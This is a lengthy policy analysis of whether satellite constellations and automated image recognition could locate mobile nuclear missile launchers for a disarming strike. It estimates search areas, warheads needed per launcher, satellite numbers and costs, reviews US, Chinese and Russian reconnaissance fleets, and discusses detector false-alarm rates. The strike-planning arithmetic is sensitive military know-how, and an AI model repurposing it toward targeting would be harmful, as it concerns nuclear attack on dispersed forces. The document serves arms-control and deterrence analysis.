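After a 7-minute gap, a target moving at up to 40 km/h could be anywhere within 4.7 km of its last known position, an area of about 68 square kilometres. After a 45-minute gap, the radius is 30 km and the area is about 2,800 square kilometres. The gap is about six times as long, but the area is about 41 times as large. A radar satellite would need about three pictures of 5 km by 5 km to search the smaller circle and more than 110 to search the larger one, which would keep growing during the search.

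The average waits for the largest and smallest constellations in the table are also 7 and 45 minutes, but an average wait is shorter than a gap. Some requests come while a satellite is in view and involve no wait, and the rest come on average halfway through a gap. If all gaps were equally long, a 7-minute average wait would imply gaps of about 20 minutes, and a 45-minute wait would imply gaps of about 100 minutes. Real gaps are uneven, so some would be longer.

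| Time since last observation | Radius at 40 km/h | Area at 20 km/h | Area at 40 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 4.7 km | 17 sq km | 68 sq km |
| 20 minutes | 13 km | 140 sq km | 560 sq km |
| 45 minutes | 30 km | 710 sq km | 2,800 sq km |
| 100 minutes | 67 km | 3,500 sq km | 14,000 sq km |

Short gaps can add up to a long one. Suppose a launcher drives at 40 km/h during a 15-minute gap, hides before the next satellite arrives, and does the same in the next three gaps. After one gap, it could be anywhere in an area of about 310 square kilometres. After four gaps, it has driven unseen for an hour and the area is about 5,000 square kilometres. An unsigned research proposal in the Stanton Foundation's *Stanton 2021 Nuclear Security Grant Program* (2021) argues that scholars have underrated this effect. A crew that can predict the satellites' passes can move tens of kilometres in each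 gap, and the attacker's uncertainty grows until something exposes the launcher again.

The attacker can also learn from not detecting the launcher. If a radar covers the only road out of a valley and detects no vehicle, the launcher is probably still in the valley. The proposal therefore represents the attacker's knowledge as a map of how likely the launcher is to be in each place. The area where the launcher could be grows during gaps between passes and shrinks whenever a satellite finds it or rules out a route. The circle is a simpler version of this map and marks its outer limit.

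### Roads, delays and flight time

A heavy launcher rarely drives off-road, so the circle usually overstates the area to search. On a single road with no turnings, a 45-minute gap at 40 km/h leaves 60 km of road to check, 30 km in each direction. The total is much larger in a road network. Li uses a Chinese average of 0.17 km of road per square kilometre, which gives about 480 km of road in a circle of 2,800 square kilometres. Roads also bend, so a launcher that has driven 30 km is usually less than 30 km from where it started.

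Rough terrain slows the launcher, which further reduces the area it could have reached. Li uses a speed limit of 20 km/h for China's lowest grade of standard road in uneven country and 40 km/h in flat country, and halving the speed cuts the area to a quarter. A launcher too heavy for ordinary roads would also have fewer places to go. Li estimates that the loaded launcher for the DF-31, a Chinese intercontinental missile, weighs 55.7 tonnes, just under the 56.1 tonnes allowed by China's road standard. Li suspects that the designers accepted a smaller warhead and a shorter range to stay within the limit.

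Delays after the observation give the launcher time to keep driving while the data travel to the attacker. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a radar scanning a wide area for moving vehicles in fine detail would produce about 18 gigabits of data per second. A channel on NASA's relay satellites carried only 0.8 gigabits per second, which would have delayed the results by 40 to 180 minutes. A laser relay that the Air Force was planning would have cut the delay to between 2 and 7 minutes. Operators could avoid almost all of the delay by scanning only a 10 km by 10 km square, which works if they already know roughly where the launcher is. Computers on board the satellite could also remove the delay by processing the data there and sending down only the finished tracks.

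A position also gets older while the weapon is in flight. If it is 7 minutes old when the data reach the ground, analysis and approval take 10 minutes, and the missile flies for 14, the launcher has had 31 minutes to move. At 40 km/h, the area it could be in grows from 68 square kilometres when the data arrive to about 1,340 when the missile lands. Better satellites can shorten only part of that time. Even an attacker who watched the launcher until the moment of firing would face an area of about 270 square kilometres when the missile landed, unless the missile could receive new coordinates in flight.

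Li, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, calculated how much flight time alone would hinder a nuclear attack on a mobile launcher. In the model, the United States knows where a Chinese launcher is and fires from a submarine 4,000 km away. The launcher keeps driving during the 14 minutes the missile takes to arrive, so the attacker has to cover every road it could have reached. A 100-kiloton warhead destroys a launcher within 2.9 km, so each warhead covers nearly 6 km of road.

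| Launcher's speed | Warheads needed at average road density | Warheads needed in a very dense road network |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 2 | 4 |
| 40 km/h | 8 | 16 |
| 90 km/h | 40 | 80 |

Li assumed that China would have about 20 such launchers. If they moved at 40 km/h or less, destroying all of them would take at most 320 warheads, and Li counted about 3,070 on American land-based and submarine missiles. Li concluded that moving would not save 20 launchers if the United States could locate all of them when it fired. At 8 to 16 warheads per missile, an attacker would need about 1,060 to 2,110 warheads to destroy the 132 mobile intercontinental missiles that China has today.

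Li's result depends heavily on how old the launcher's position is when the missile leaves. If the position is already 45 minutes old, the launcher has 59 minutes to drive instead of 14. At 40 km/h and average road density, the attacker then needs about 140 warheads per launcher instead of 8. Attacking 20 launchers would take about 2,800 warheads, nearly all the American missile warheads Li counted. The gap between satellite passes can therefore determine whether such an attack is possible, even for an attacker with a very large arsenal.

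### How long a radar can hold one launcher

While a radar satellite is overhead, an attacker has to follow the launcher without confusing it with other traffic. The Congressional Budget Office considers it enough to scan the same ground every ten minutes when tracking an army division, which moves slowly and contains many vehicles. A single launcher can stop, start or turn at any moment, so the radar has to check it about every ten seconds. At that rate, and with cautious assumptions about processing, a radar with a 40-square-metre antenna could watch about 8,000 square kilometres of North Korea while overhead.

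To estimate how long a track would last, the office ran a statistical model many times with different inputs. In the model, a vehicle drives at 10 metres per second and changes course at random, and there are one to four similar vehicles in every two square kilometres. The radar scans every ten seconds and detects the vehicle 95 per cent of the time. Small errors in position and speed build up until the software can no longer distinguish the tracked vehicle from the others.

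The average track lasted between one and four minutes with the 40-square-metre antennas, even in the constellation of 21 satellites. With 100-square-metre antennas it lasted five or six minutes, and 16 to 19 minutes in the most favourable runs. The office judged the average tracks too short for a strike aircraft to reach the target.

The model probably underestimates what tracking software could do. Real launchers follow roads, and a better program could use the road map and the details of each echo to pick out the right vehicle. The office acknowledged this but had no detailed design to test. However, the model overstates how easily radar can detect a launcher, because it assumes a speed of 10 metres per second (36 km/h), and a vehicle moving that fast is much easier to detect than a launcher moving slowly along a mountain road.

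### How many satellites

The Congressional Budget Office, Li and MacDonald reached different answers mainly because they gave the satellites different tasks. The office asked how many radar satellites would be needed to find a launcher that had just fired a short-range missile, in the three to four minutes before it drove away. It considered constellations of up to 54 satellites and calculated that meeting 95 per cent of requests within four minutes would take about 35 satellites under the best assumptions and about 50 under the worst.

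This task is easier than finding a hidden nuclear force, because the missile's exhaust reveals the launch site and the radar has to be in position only once. An attacker planning a disarming strike has no exhaust to detect and must locate every launcher at the same time.

Li began with 21 radars, the number then under discussion in Washington, and asked whether they could follow a Chinese launcher continuously. In Li's model, they cover 96 per cent of the area of interest and detect vehicles moving towards or away from them as slowly as 2.4 km/h. The Congressional Budget Office found that 21 radars would have a vehicle moving at 36 km/h in view for 40 to 67 per cent of the time, depending on latitude, and only if signal processing worked almost perfectly. Li's radars performed much better partly because Li gave each one a full circle of view, while the office's radars could look into only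 a quarter of the circle at once and had to turn to see the rest.

Even with these generous assumptions, Li concluded that the radars could not track a launcher continuously if China used simple countermeasures. The number of satellites needed depends especially on the strength of the launcher's radar echo. A weaker echo shortens the distance at which each radar can detect the launcher, so each satellite covers less ground. Engineers express echo strength as an area, and the American design assumed 10 square metres. Li calculated that keeping the same coverage would require 50 satellites if the echo fell to 2 square metres, 200 at 0.2 square metres, and 2,139 at 0.01 square metres, the theoretical limit for a shielded launcher.

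MacDonald designed several radar constellations and simulated their orbits, using repeated random trials to estimate how often they would detect launchers. He also modeled the attacker's uncertainty about where the launchers were. He then planned nuclear attacks by covering the areas where the launchers might be with tiles, once for an adversary comparable to the attacker and once for a weaker one. He found that tracking launchers well enough for the attack would take 50 or more satellites, depending on conditions, and cost a few hundred billion dollars in total.

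MacDonald's 50 satellites are close to the upper end of the office's range, but the tasks are very different. The office's radars had to reach a known site within four minutes so that an aircraft could attack one launcher with a conventional weapon. MacDonald's had to track a whole force accurately enough for nuclear warheads, which can destroy a target even if its estimated position is off by several kilometres. Tracking a whole force is harder, but the warheads' greater destructive power partly offsets that difficulty.

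Of the three estimates, MacDonald's is the most relevant to a disarming strike, and its figure of 50 is better read as a minimum than as a guarantee. MacDonald's *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023) argued that scholars had vastly underestimated the difficulty of tracking mobile launchers because they implicitly assumed states would operate them badly. The Stanton Foundation proposal also predicts that an attacker would need dozens of radars, although it describes its findings as tentative.

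### What the satellites would cost

The Congressional Budget Office estimated the 20-year cost of its constellations in 2007 dollars. Five satellites would cost $26 billion to $40 billion, nine would cost $35 billion to $52 billion, and 21 would cost $66 billion to $94 billion. Nine satellites with the larger antenna would cost $53 billion to $77 billion. The lower figures apply if development goes smoothly, and the higher ones include the cost overruns usual in American military space programmes.

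These figures are roughly consistent with MacDonald's. If development is a fixed cost and all other costs grow in proportion to the number of satellites, 50 satellites would cost about $140 billion to $200 billion in 2007 dollars, and more in today's dollars. On the same assumptions, the 150 satellites needed for 90 per cent imaging coverage would cost $400 billion to $560 billion, although building so many would probably make each one cheaper.

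Launch prices have very little effect on the estimates, which predate cheap launches and small commercial satellites. The office assumed about $200 million per rocket, with three satellites on each. The 21-satellite constellation needed 14 rockets over 20 years, including those for replacements, for a total of $2.8 billion, or 3 to 4 per cent of the overall cost. Free launches would have lowered the low estimate only from $66 billion to about $63 billion.

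Cheaper satellites would make more difference. The office expected each one to cost $600 million to $710 million, and two generations of them account for about $25 billion of the $66 billion total. If satellites cost a tenth as much and launches were free, the total would still be about $41 billion. Most of that would go to development, ground stations, management, operations and data processing. Operating costs would fall too, because the office estimated them partly from the price of the satellites.

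Much cheaper radar satellites already existed in 2007. The German manufacturer of SAR-Lupe, a military imaging satellite, offered the design to other governments for about $50 million, or less than $75 million with launch. But SAR-Lupe's antenna measured only about 9 square metres, and the whole satellite had to turn to point the beam. The office's design had a 40-square-metre antenna that could steer its beam electronically, using about 104,000 small transmitting and receiving modules. At $2,500 each, the modules would cost $260 million per satellite, and the office had already assumed that new manufacturing methods would more than halve their price. If the price fell by another 90 percent, the satellite would still cost about $330 million.

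Today's small commercial satellites are well suited to closing gaps in imaging, because the length of a gap depends mostly on the number of satellites, but they are much less suited to searching large areas for moving vehicles. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that the small ICEYE satellites have about a hundredth of the search power of the 2007 designs. The price of a small satellite is therefore a poor guide to the cost of tracking launchers. If it were a tenth of the price of a large one, the same amount of searching would still cost ten times as much.

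Satellites in low orbit wear out or fall back to Earth and have to be replaced. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026), a study of space-based missile interceptors, calls launching a constellation "merely a down payment" for this reason. The Congressional Budget Office assumed that the radar satellites in its analysis would last ten years and need replacing once over two decades. Some of the smaller radar satellites of the time had a design life of five years. An operator would have to buy four generations of those instead of two, so each satellite would have to cost half as much to keep the total the same.

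## The surveillance satellites in orbit and on order

The United States has put more than 200 reconnaissance satellites into orbit in recent years, about four times the 50 that MacDonald gives as a minimum for tracking mobile launchers. The two numbers are hard to compare because MacDonald's satellites all use radar for that one task, while the American ones carry several kinds of sensor and serve users all over the world. The first American satellites designed to track ground vehicles are not due until 2028.

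### The American constellation in low orbit

The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) buys and operates America's spy satellites. It used to depend on a few large, expensive ones, and it still flies some of them. In 2024 it began launching a constellation of cheaper satellites, which combine commercially available spacecraft with government sensors. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NRO's Proliferated Satellite Constellation Outperforming Expectations* put the constellation at nearly 200 satellites with a variety of payloads, which made it the largest fleet any government operates. In March 2026, the agency's second-in-command told Congress that more than 200 new satellites were in orbit (Adkins, 2026, *Statement for the Record of Mr. William Adkins*). He said the NRO mainly collects images, radar data and intercepted signals. The number of satellites carrying each kind of sensor is secret.

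Defense One (2024) reported that launches would continue through 2028 and that the NRO hoped to quadruple its satellites in orbit over a decade. Christopher Scolese, then the NRO's director, was already confident about the effect on America's rivals, saying "you can't hide because you're constantly being looked at."

The NRO's own output figures make that hard to take literally. In an April speech, *Vigilance Without Delay*, Adkins (2026) said the constellation made more than 400,000 collections in 2025, or about 1,100 a day. The agency has not explained what counts as a collection. If each were a fine radar image covering 5 km by 5 km, the year's total would cover about 10 million square kilometres, enough to image China roughly once. Coarser images would cover far more ground, and the fleet was probably still growing during 2025. Even so, 1,100 collections a day worldwide are too few to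 keep constant watch on every road a launcher might use.

Adkins says that artificial intelligence lets the satellites adjust their own tasks and coordinate with one another. In principle, a satellite that detects a vehicle could direct the next one to the same spot without waiting for an operator on the ground, which would shorten the gaps in tracking. Adkins gives no timings and does not mention any test against a moving vehicle.

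### Satellites to track ground vehicles

The US Air Force has retired JSTARS, the radar aircraft it used to track vehicles. Under a May 2023 agreement, the NRO buys replacement satellites with Space Force money to meet the armed forces' requirements (Breaking Defense, 2024). Satellites can look far inside a defended country, where a large radar aircraft would not survive for long.

In August 2025 Lieutenant General DeAnna Burt, the Space Force's operations chief, seemed to say that the first ground-tracking satellites would launch within a year. The Space Force then corrected the record. According to Breaking Defense (2025), the satellites due for launch over the following year could "enable" ground tracking but were not built for it. C4ISRNET gives a 2028 launch date for the first dedicated satellites and says the supporting satellites already in orbit include low-end radars and cameras.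 Burt refused to say how many satellites the finished constellation will have, and GovExec (2025) reports that the number is classified.

The 77th Surveillance Squadron, which will run the mission, formed on 31 July 2026 at a temporary base in North Dakota, according to the Space Force announcement *Space Delta 7 Activates 77th Surveillance Squadron* (Ayre, 2026). It works under a programme whose acronym stands for find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, nearly the same six steps that an attacker must complete against a launcher. Ayre describes a future constellation of "hundreds" of satellites that will continuously watch targets on land, at sea and in the air.

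The squadron should have 45 posts in 2027 and 61 in 2028, if Congress approves the money. Filling one seat around the clock takes four or five people, so 61 posts would keep about a dozen people on duty at once. A team that size could follow a large force of launchers only if software, or analysts elsewhere, did nearly all the tracking.

The published budget is also small. SpaceNews' *Pentagon budget affirms Space Force role tracking moving targets from orbit* lists mobile missile launchers among the ground programme's targets and reports planned spending over five years of $2.6 billion to buy satellites and $3.1 billion for research and development. If the $2.6 billion had to buy 100 satellites, each could cost at most $26 million. Each of the Congressional Budget Office's 2007 radars would have cost more than twenty times as much, even before adjusting for two decades of inflation. Either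 the new satellites are far simpler than those radars, manufacturing has become much cheaper, or much of the money is in other budgets. The last is a serious possibility, because Breaking Defense's *Space Force programs supporting Golden Dome see big FY27 budget boost* (2026) notes that any contribution from the NRO's own budget is classified, as are the technical details.

### Satellites to track aircraft

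A second programme, to track aircraft and cruise missiles, now has a larger budget request than the ground programme. Defense Daily's *Space Force Requests More Than $8 Billion For Space-Based AMTI* reports procurement requests for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, of more than $7 billion for airborne targets and $1 billion for ground targets. Most of the difference comes from Golden Dome, the Trump administration's planned missile-defence system, which would use the satellites to follow incoming missiles. The Pentagon requested the $7 billion in a separate spending package, so the money depends on a vote outside the normal defence budget.

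The Space Force has signed its main contracts quickly. It chose nine eligible companies in April 2026. Space Systems Command's *U.S. Space Force Accelerates Fielding Space Based Airborne Target Indicator Program* announced a $4.16 billion award to SpaceX, which DefenseScoop's *Space Force awards $615M in deals for second batch of aircraft-tracking satellites* (2026) dates to May. The Space Force expects this award to put a first constellation in orbit by 2028. In August, the Space Force gave three more companies a total of $615 million to develop different kinds of sensor, as Space Systems Command's *Space Force accelerates SB-AMTI capabilities with multi-vendor awards* reports. Rocket Lab received $397 million of that, according to Breaking Defense's *Space Force awards 3 firms $615M to track airborne targets* (2026). The other two are STR, a Massachusetts company, and a firm that the Space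 Force won't name. SpaceX also won a $1.6 billion contract to launch the satellites.

All of this was still on order in the autumn of 2026. SatNews' *U.S. Space Force Deploys On-Orbit Space Control Weapons* (2026) reported in September that the first launches were in preparation. The official schedule, according to Aviation Week's *Space Force Expects Demonstrable AMTI Capability In Two Years*, is to provide regional coverage within two years and deliver the full constellation by 2028. That would be fast for a military space programme, and the Space Force's correction about the ground satellites is a reason to be cautious about launch dates.

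A radar that tracks aircraft may not detect launchers. An aircraft approaching at 250 metres per second stands out from ground clutter even with a short antenna, but a slow launcher does not. A radar designed only for aircraft could therefore have an antenna too short to pick out most lorries. The satellites' designers may have chosen an antenna long enough to track both, since the 77th Squadron is responsible for both, but its size is secret.

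Spending on communications could help the ground mission sooner by getting radar data to commanders faster. Breaking Defense's Golden Dome report describes requests of $1.48 billion for a network to carry sensor data to weapons and another $1.6 billion for communications satellites in low orbit. The budget doesn't specify which constellations will form the backbone of that network. The Space Force is also buying about 30 infrared satellites for medium orbit, which will detect missile launches but not hidden launchers. The first nine are due for launch in early 2027.

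### Who decides where the satellites look

A satellite can help an attacker track a launcher only if its operators point it at the right place. Three American agencies share control of the satellites. The NRO flies them. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery, has traditionally decided what they should photograph and who gets the results first. For the ground-tracking satellites, however, the Space Force arranged with the NRO to handle military commanders' requests itself. ExecutiveGov quotes a former intelligence official as saying that the NGA felt it was "being completely cut out of the loop".

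Markham (2026), the NGA's deputy director, told Congress in *Testimony of Mr. Brett Markham* that Space Force personnel now work inside the NGA's joint centre in Virginia, where both sides weigh competing requests. He describes less conflict between the agencies than the earlier account does, as might be expected given his position. GovExec reports that the ground-tracking data will go first to a squadron in the Indo-Pacific and later to other commands.

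Sharing a room does not create more satellite time. In a war with China, commanders would want the same radars to find ships, air-defence batteries and conventional missile launchers, all of which could be firing at American forces. Tracking every nuclear launcher as well would leave less capacity for those tasks. Adkins told Congress that the NRO's collection systems are "considerable, but still finite", and repeated the point at a conference in August.

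### China

According to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet*, the Chinese military benefits from more than 510 satellites that can gather intelligence with optical, multispectral, radar or radio sensors. China had 1,506 payloads of all kinds in orbit by mid-2026 and was aiming for 140 launches that year.

The figure of 510 is probably out of date. DevX reported the same number from an early-2025 edition of the fact sheet, when China had about 1,060 satellites of all kinds. That total has since grown by about 40 per cent, although many of the new ones may be communications satellites. The figure also seems to include satellites that do surveillance and reconnaissance only part of the time. In December 2024, SpaceNews reported that the Pentagon counted more than 360 Chinese satellites dedicated to that work.

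The core of the fleet is the Yaogan ("remote sensing") series, which includes satellites that carry cameras, imaging radars or radio receivers. Envisioning, a technology research website, counts at least 178 Yaogan satellites and estimates 10 to 20 launches a year, but these figures are unofficial. Some fly in groups, which shortens the wait between passes over places such as the Taiwan Strait.

China has also put surveillance satellites in geostationary orbit. It launched a radar satellite, Ludi Tance-4, in August 2023 and an optical one, Yaogan-41, four months later. The radar's resolution is about 20 metres, so a mobile launcher would take up roughly one pixel. A large warship is a much more suitable target because it is many times longer and contrasts with the sea around it.

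Commercial and experimental projects add to the military fleet. Jilin-1, a commercial constellation of more than 100 satellites, takes detailed optical pictures. In May 2025 China launched the first 12 of a planned 2,800 satellites with computers powerful enough to run AI programs. Processing pictures in orbit could remove much of the delay in sending raw data to the ground.

The U.S. Space Force worries that this fleet will help China find aircraft carriers, expeditionary forces and air wings. The United States has no mobile launchers for the satellites to track. India and Russia have more reason to fear for their launchers, since both keep part of their land-based nuclear force on vehicles within range of Chinese missiles.

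### Russia

Russia's reconnaissance fleet is much smaller than either of the other two, but it may have had a direct effect on a recent war. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran reportedly used Russian satellites to target US bases in Middle East* summarises a September 2026 CNN report, which cited two US officials who said that Russian satellites might have passed Iran information about American bases. CNN's analysis of orbital data found that Russian satellites had flown over several targets shortly before Iranian attacks. Some of these satellites take optical, infrared or radar images, and others intercept radio signals. One attack, on Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia on 27 March, injured 12 American soldiers and destroyed a radar aircraft.

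The timing suggests Russian help but is weak evidence on its own. Low-orbit satellites pass over most places regularly, so some would have flown over the base before an attack whether or not Russia was helping. The officials' statements are stronger evidence. The argument that Iran could not have struck so precisely without Russian help is doubtful, because commercial pictures of the base also existed. The Jerusalem Post published one with its story, taken by Planet in February, that shows aircraft parked there.

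If the report is right, a state with few satellites of its own can use another state's to attack a base. An aircraft on a known airfield is a far easier target than a dispersed launcher, because it may stay parked for hours and the attacker already knows which few square kilometres to photograph.

### Commercial pictures

Private companies now sell optical and radar images that only a few governments could obtain a generation ago, and those governments have become large customers. *New Report Tracks Space Force Spending on Commercial Data* (Albon, 2026) describes a congressional audit covering January 2023 to September 2025. The NRO spent an average of $300 million to $500 million a year on commercial data and services, and the NGA spent $25 million to $125 million a year. The Space Force spent nearly $124 million over the whole period. Markham says one NGA service delivered more than 325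 million unclassified images in 2025 and has more than 400,000 users.

Companies advertise how often their satellites revisit a place, but customers usually wait much longer than the revisit time. The order has to reach the satellite, a camera needs daylight and clear sky, and someone has to download and interpret the picture. Payload describes a Space Force programme that buys finished analysis from commercial firms and aims to deliver it within 24 to 72 hours. That may be soon enough for strategic warning but is far too late for targeting.

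Commercial satellite images matter most to states and armed groups that have no reconnaissance satellites. They can buy images of an enemy's bases or download those that companies and news organisations publish. At a congressional hearing in March 2026, Representative Seth Moulton praised this openness but said that Iran had shown how it could also be "a real problem". Companies can refuse customers or delay publication, but a government can compel only those within its jurisdiction to do so.

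### How the fleets compare with the published thresholds

The table separates satellites in orbit from those that governments have only ordered or announced.

| Fleet | In orbit in late 2026 | Ordered or announced |
|---|---|---|
| American reconnaissance | More than 200 recent satellites, most of them in the low-orbit constellation | Launches through 2028; four times as many satellites within a decade |
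| American ground tracking | Supporting radars and cameras only | First dedicated satellites in 2028; number secret |
| American aircraft tracking | First launches in preparation in September | First constellation by 2028 |
| Chinese reconnaissance | More than 510, including part-time and commercial satellites | More launches each year; 2,800 computing satellites |
| Russian reconnaissance | A much smaller fleet with optical, infrared, radar and radio sensors | Unclear |

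The American fleet may already be large enough to take still pictures of a given place with only short gaps between them. If all 200 satellites carried imaging radars as capable as those in the Congressional Budget Office's study, the place would be in view 96 per cent of the time, according to the study's formula. If only 50 did, the figure would be 55 per cent. A place in view may still go unphotographed, because a radar with hundreds of places in view can photograph only a few at once.

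Following moving vehicles is much harder. By Fetter and Sankaran's estimate of search power, 200 radars like ICEYE's would search only about as much ground as two of the 2007 designs. The NRO's satellites may be far more powerful than ICEYE's, so they could match anywhere from a handful to well over a hundred of the 2007 designs. MacDonald's threshold of 50 falls inside that range.

The Space Force plans "hundreds" of satellites, which would exceed MacDonald's threshold. They would also reach the 200 that Li calculated for launchers whose radar echo is a fiftieth of the American design assumption, but not the 2,139 for launchers with the best possible shielding. These comparisons assume that each satellite performs as well as the radars in those studies.

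Outsiders can't check that assumption because the Pentagon doesn't publish the radars' power and antenna size, the slowest vehicle they can detect, the delay before data reach a commander, or the share of the fleet free to look for launchers. Breaking Defense reports that the Pentagon increasingly withholds even contractors' names and contract values. Adkins says that the constellation is "performing better than expected", but the NRO has never published the performance it expected. Military planners in Moscow and Beijing face the same uncertainty unless their spies know more, and they have good reason to prepare for the higher estimates.

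## How machine analysis turns images into tracked targets

An attacker can't use a satellite picture until a person or software finds the launcher in it, and there are far more pictures than people can review. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, an American satellite-imaging company, said one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by the Washington think tank CSIS. At that rate, Maxar would need about 31,000 analysts to keep up. Software now does much of the initial review, which speeds up some steps between requesting a picture and striking a target much more than others.

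### From a request to an alarm

The first step is tasking, or deciding which satellite looks where. Planners on the ground used to draw up the schedule, but AI can now adjust it for some American satellites, according to Adkins. A program can reorder the queue almost instantly, but the satellite still has to fly within view of the location, so the revisit gap remains.

Searching the picture on board the satellite avoids the delay of sending raw data to the ground. *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) describes a program that runs on a compact Nvidia processor and takes 16 milliseconds to search its input for camouflaged vehicles. A radar picture of 5 km by 5 km, with pixels 0.25 metres wide, divides into about 1,000 tiles of 640 by 640 pixels. At 16 milliseconds per tile, the search would take about 16 seconds. The program was not tested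 on a satellite, where power and radiation limit the hardware. A radar satellite would also have to compute the picture from its echoes before searching it. But even at a tenth of the speed, the search itself would take less than three minutes.

The program that searches the picture is called a detector. It is usually a neural network, which contains a very large number of adjustable values. Engineers show it labelled examples and adjust the values until its output matches the labels. The detector then draws a box around each possible launcher in a new picture and gives it a score. The operator sets the minimum score, or threshold, for an alarm. Recall is the share of real launchers that the detector flags, and precision is the share of its alarms that are real. A lower threshold raises recall but usually reduces precision.

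Detection software now does much of the scanning that analysts once did by eye. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September 2026 that commanders who used to wait hours for new satellite images now see them within minutes, with possible targets already marked (Defense One, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, 2026).

Software can also align two pictures of the same place, subtract one from the other and flag the differences. Analysts used to do this by switching back and forth between images. The method helps find launchers because most clearings and lay-bys are usually empty. However, it requires a suitable earlier picture, and it also flags changes such as a parked tractor or a felled tree. Fetter and Sankaran describe an American research effort to search satellite images and other data for signs that North Korea or another adversary is preparing to launch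 a missile.

### A hundred launchers among a million vehicles

Launchers are so rare that even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a country has a million large vehicles, of which 100 are launchers. The base rate, which is the share of all objects examined that really are the thing sought, is 1 in 10,000. A detector catches 90 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the other vehicles. It raises 90 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones:

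share of alarms that are real = 90 ÷ (90 + 1,000) ≈ 8 per cent

The manufacturer could truthfully advertise this detector as 99.9 per cent accurate, because it labels nearly all the ordinary lorries correctly.

A second look eliminates almost all the false alarms if its errors are independent of the first look's. It confirms 81 of the 90 launchers and repeats only one of the 1,000 false alarms, so almost 99 per cent of the vehicles flagged twice are launchers. But requiring both looks to flag a vehicle misses 19 of the 100 launchers. An attacker who wants to miss fewer can take three looks and accept any vehicle flagged at least twice, which finds 97 launchers and produces about three false alarms.

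Truly independent errors are hard to achieve. If a timber lorry has the length and outline of a launcher, a program that misidentifies it today will probably do so again tomorrow. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 false alarms come from lookalikes that the program misidentifies every time. After the second look, the list contains 81 launchers and about 101 other vehicles, so fewer than half the entries are launchers. A good decoy has the same effect. More looks by the same method would not remove lookalikes or decoys from the list, although a different kind of sensor might.

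Fetter and Sankaran write that a program with a false-alarm rate of only 0.01 per cent could still generate about 100 false targets for every true one. That is a tenth of the false-alarm rate in the example above, but their result implies about a million other vehicles for each launcher instead of 10,000.

An attacker can improve the base rate by searching fewer places with the same software. If other intelligence shows that all 100 launchers are in districts with only 20,000 large vehicles, the original detector produces 90 true alarms and about 20 false ones. The share of alarms that are real rises from 8 to 82 per cent.

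### How accuracy falls in unfamiliar places

Published tests show that a detection program's error rate can change drastically with a new landscape or viewing angle.

For more than 25 years, researchers have tested radar recognition on MSTAR, a public collection of aerial radar images of ten types of military vehicle. Modern networks identify the right type about 99 per cent of the time. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained and tested a network on the same images with the vehicle blacked out, leaving only a thin frame of ground. The network still identified the right type 73 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The ground around each type of vehicle was distinctive enough for the network to identify the type without seeing the vehicle.

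*ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced a larger collection to replace MSTAR, with 40 types of civilian vehicle in several kinds of landscape. Shaya trained networks on the new collection's two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and then tested them on vehicles in a factory area, a town and woodland. Random guessing would be right about 2.5 per cent of the time.

| What the network could see | Accuracy in familiar scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
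|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 97% | 23% |
| Vehicle only | 95% | 31% |
| Background only | 76% | 7% |

Hiding the background made the network more accurate in new places, because background cues that had worked on bare soil were misleading in a town. Shaya also tried a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, but it scored only 17 per cent in the new scenes.

Accuracy also falls when the viewing angle differs from those in the training images. Shaya kept the number of training images constant and varied the radar's downward angle. Average accuracy was 57 per cent when the test angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, and 26 per cent when it was 45 degrees away. Satellites image a road from many angles as they pass, so an attacker needs reference images from many angles too.

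Shaya also found that when most vehicle types had training images at the test angle and a few did not, the network recognised those few only 9 per cent of the time at a 45-degree difference. It assigned most of the vehicles in those few types to types it had seen at the test angle. When no type had training images at that angle, it recognised 22 per cent. Such a network could therefore mislabel a new or rarely photographed launcher as a familiar lorry.

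These tests are harder than military practice in some ways, because armed forces have secret images and may have better programs. But Shaya's networks had an easier task in that they received small pictures that each contained a single vehicle, so they never had to search a landscape. The pictures were also sharper than many satellite images. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) gives the resolution of ATRNet-STAR as 0.12 to 0.15 metres.

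A program can also report high confidence when it is wrong. Fetter and Sankaran describe an experimental US Air Force program trained to recognise a missile from images taken at a slant. When testers gave it images of several missiles taken from almost directly above, it was right 25 per cent of the time but reported a success rate of 90 per cent. An operator who relied on that figure would have had no reason to ask for a second look.

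Tests with ordinary cameras have run into similar problems. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) compares eight off-the-shelf detectors on a new European military collection and calls the recognition of military vehicles "a considerable challenge". *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) contrasts a typical academic collection, in which most vehicles are sharp and centred, with images from Ukraine and from military trials in France and Norway. The trials include bad weather, camouflage and small objects.

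Camouflage can prevent software from recognizing a vehicle even when it is in plain view. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) uses photographs of vehicles under branches, nets and covers designed to work at several wavelengths. Most are close-ups from the ground, so the vehicles are easy to find but similar types are hard to tell apart. The same net might hide a vehicle completely from a satellite.

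### Too few real pictures, and some false ones

The difficulty is partly a shortage of example images. Ships are easy to photograph against open water, and one public radar collection has nearly 40,000 images of them. According to *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, a well-known collection for finding vehicles has 20 images, though they are larger. Images of foreign launchers are scarcer still, and many of those available show the launchers on parade or at their bases, not where an attacker would need to recognise them. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) calls the lack of large amounts of high-quality data a fundamental limitation for military AI.

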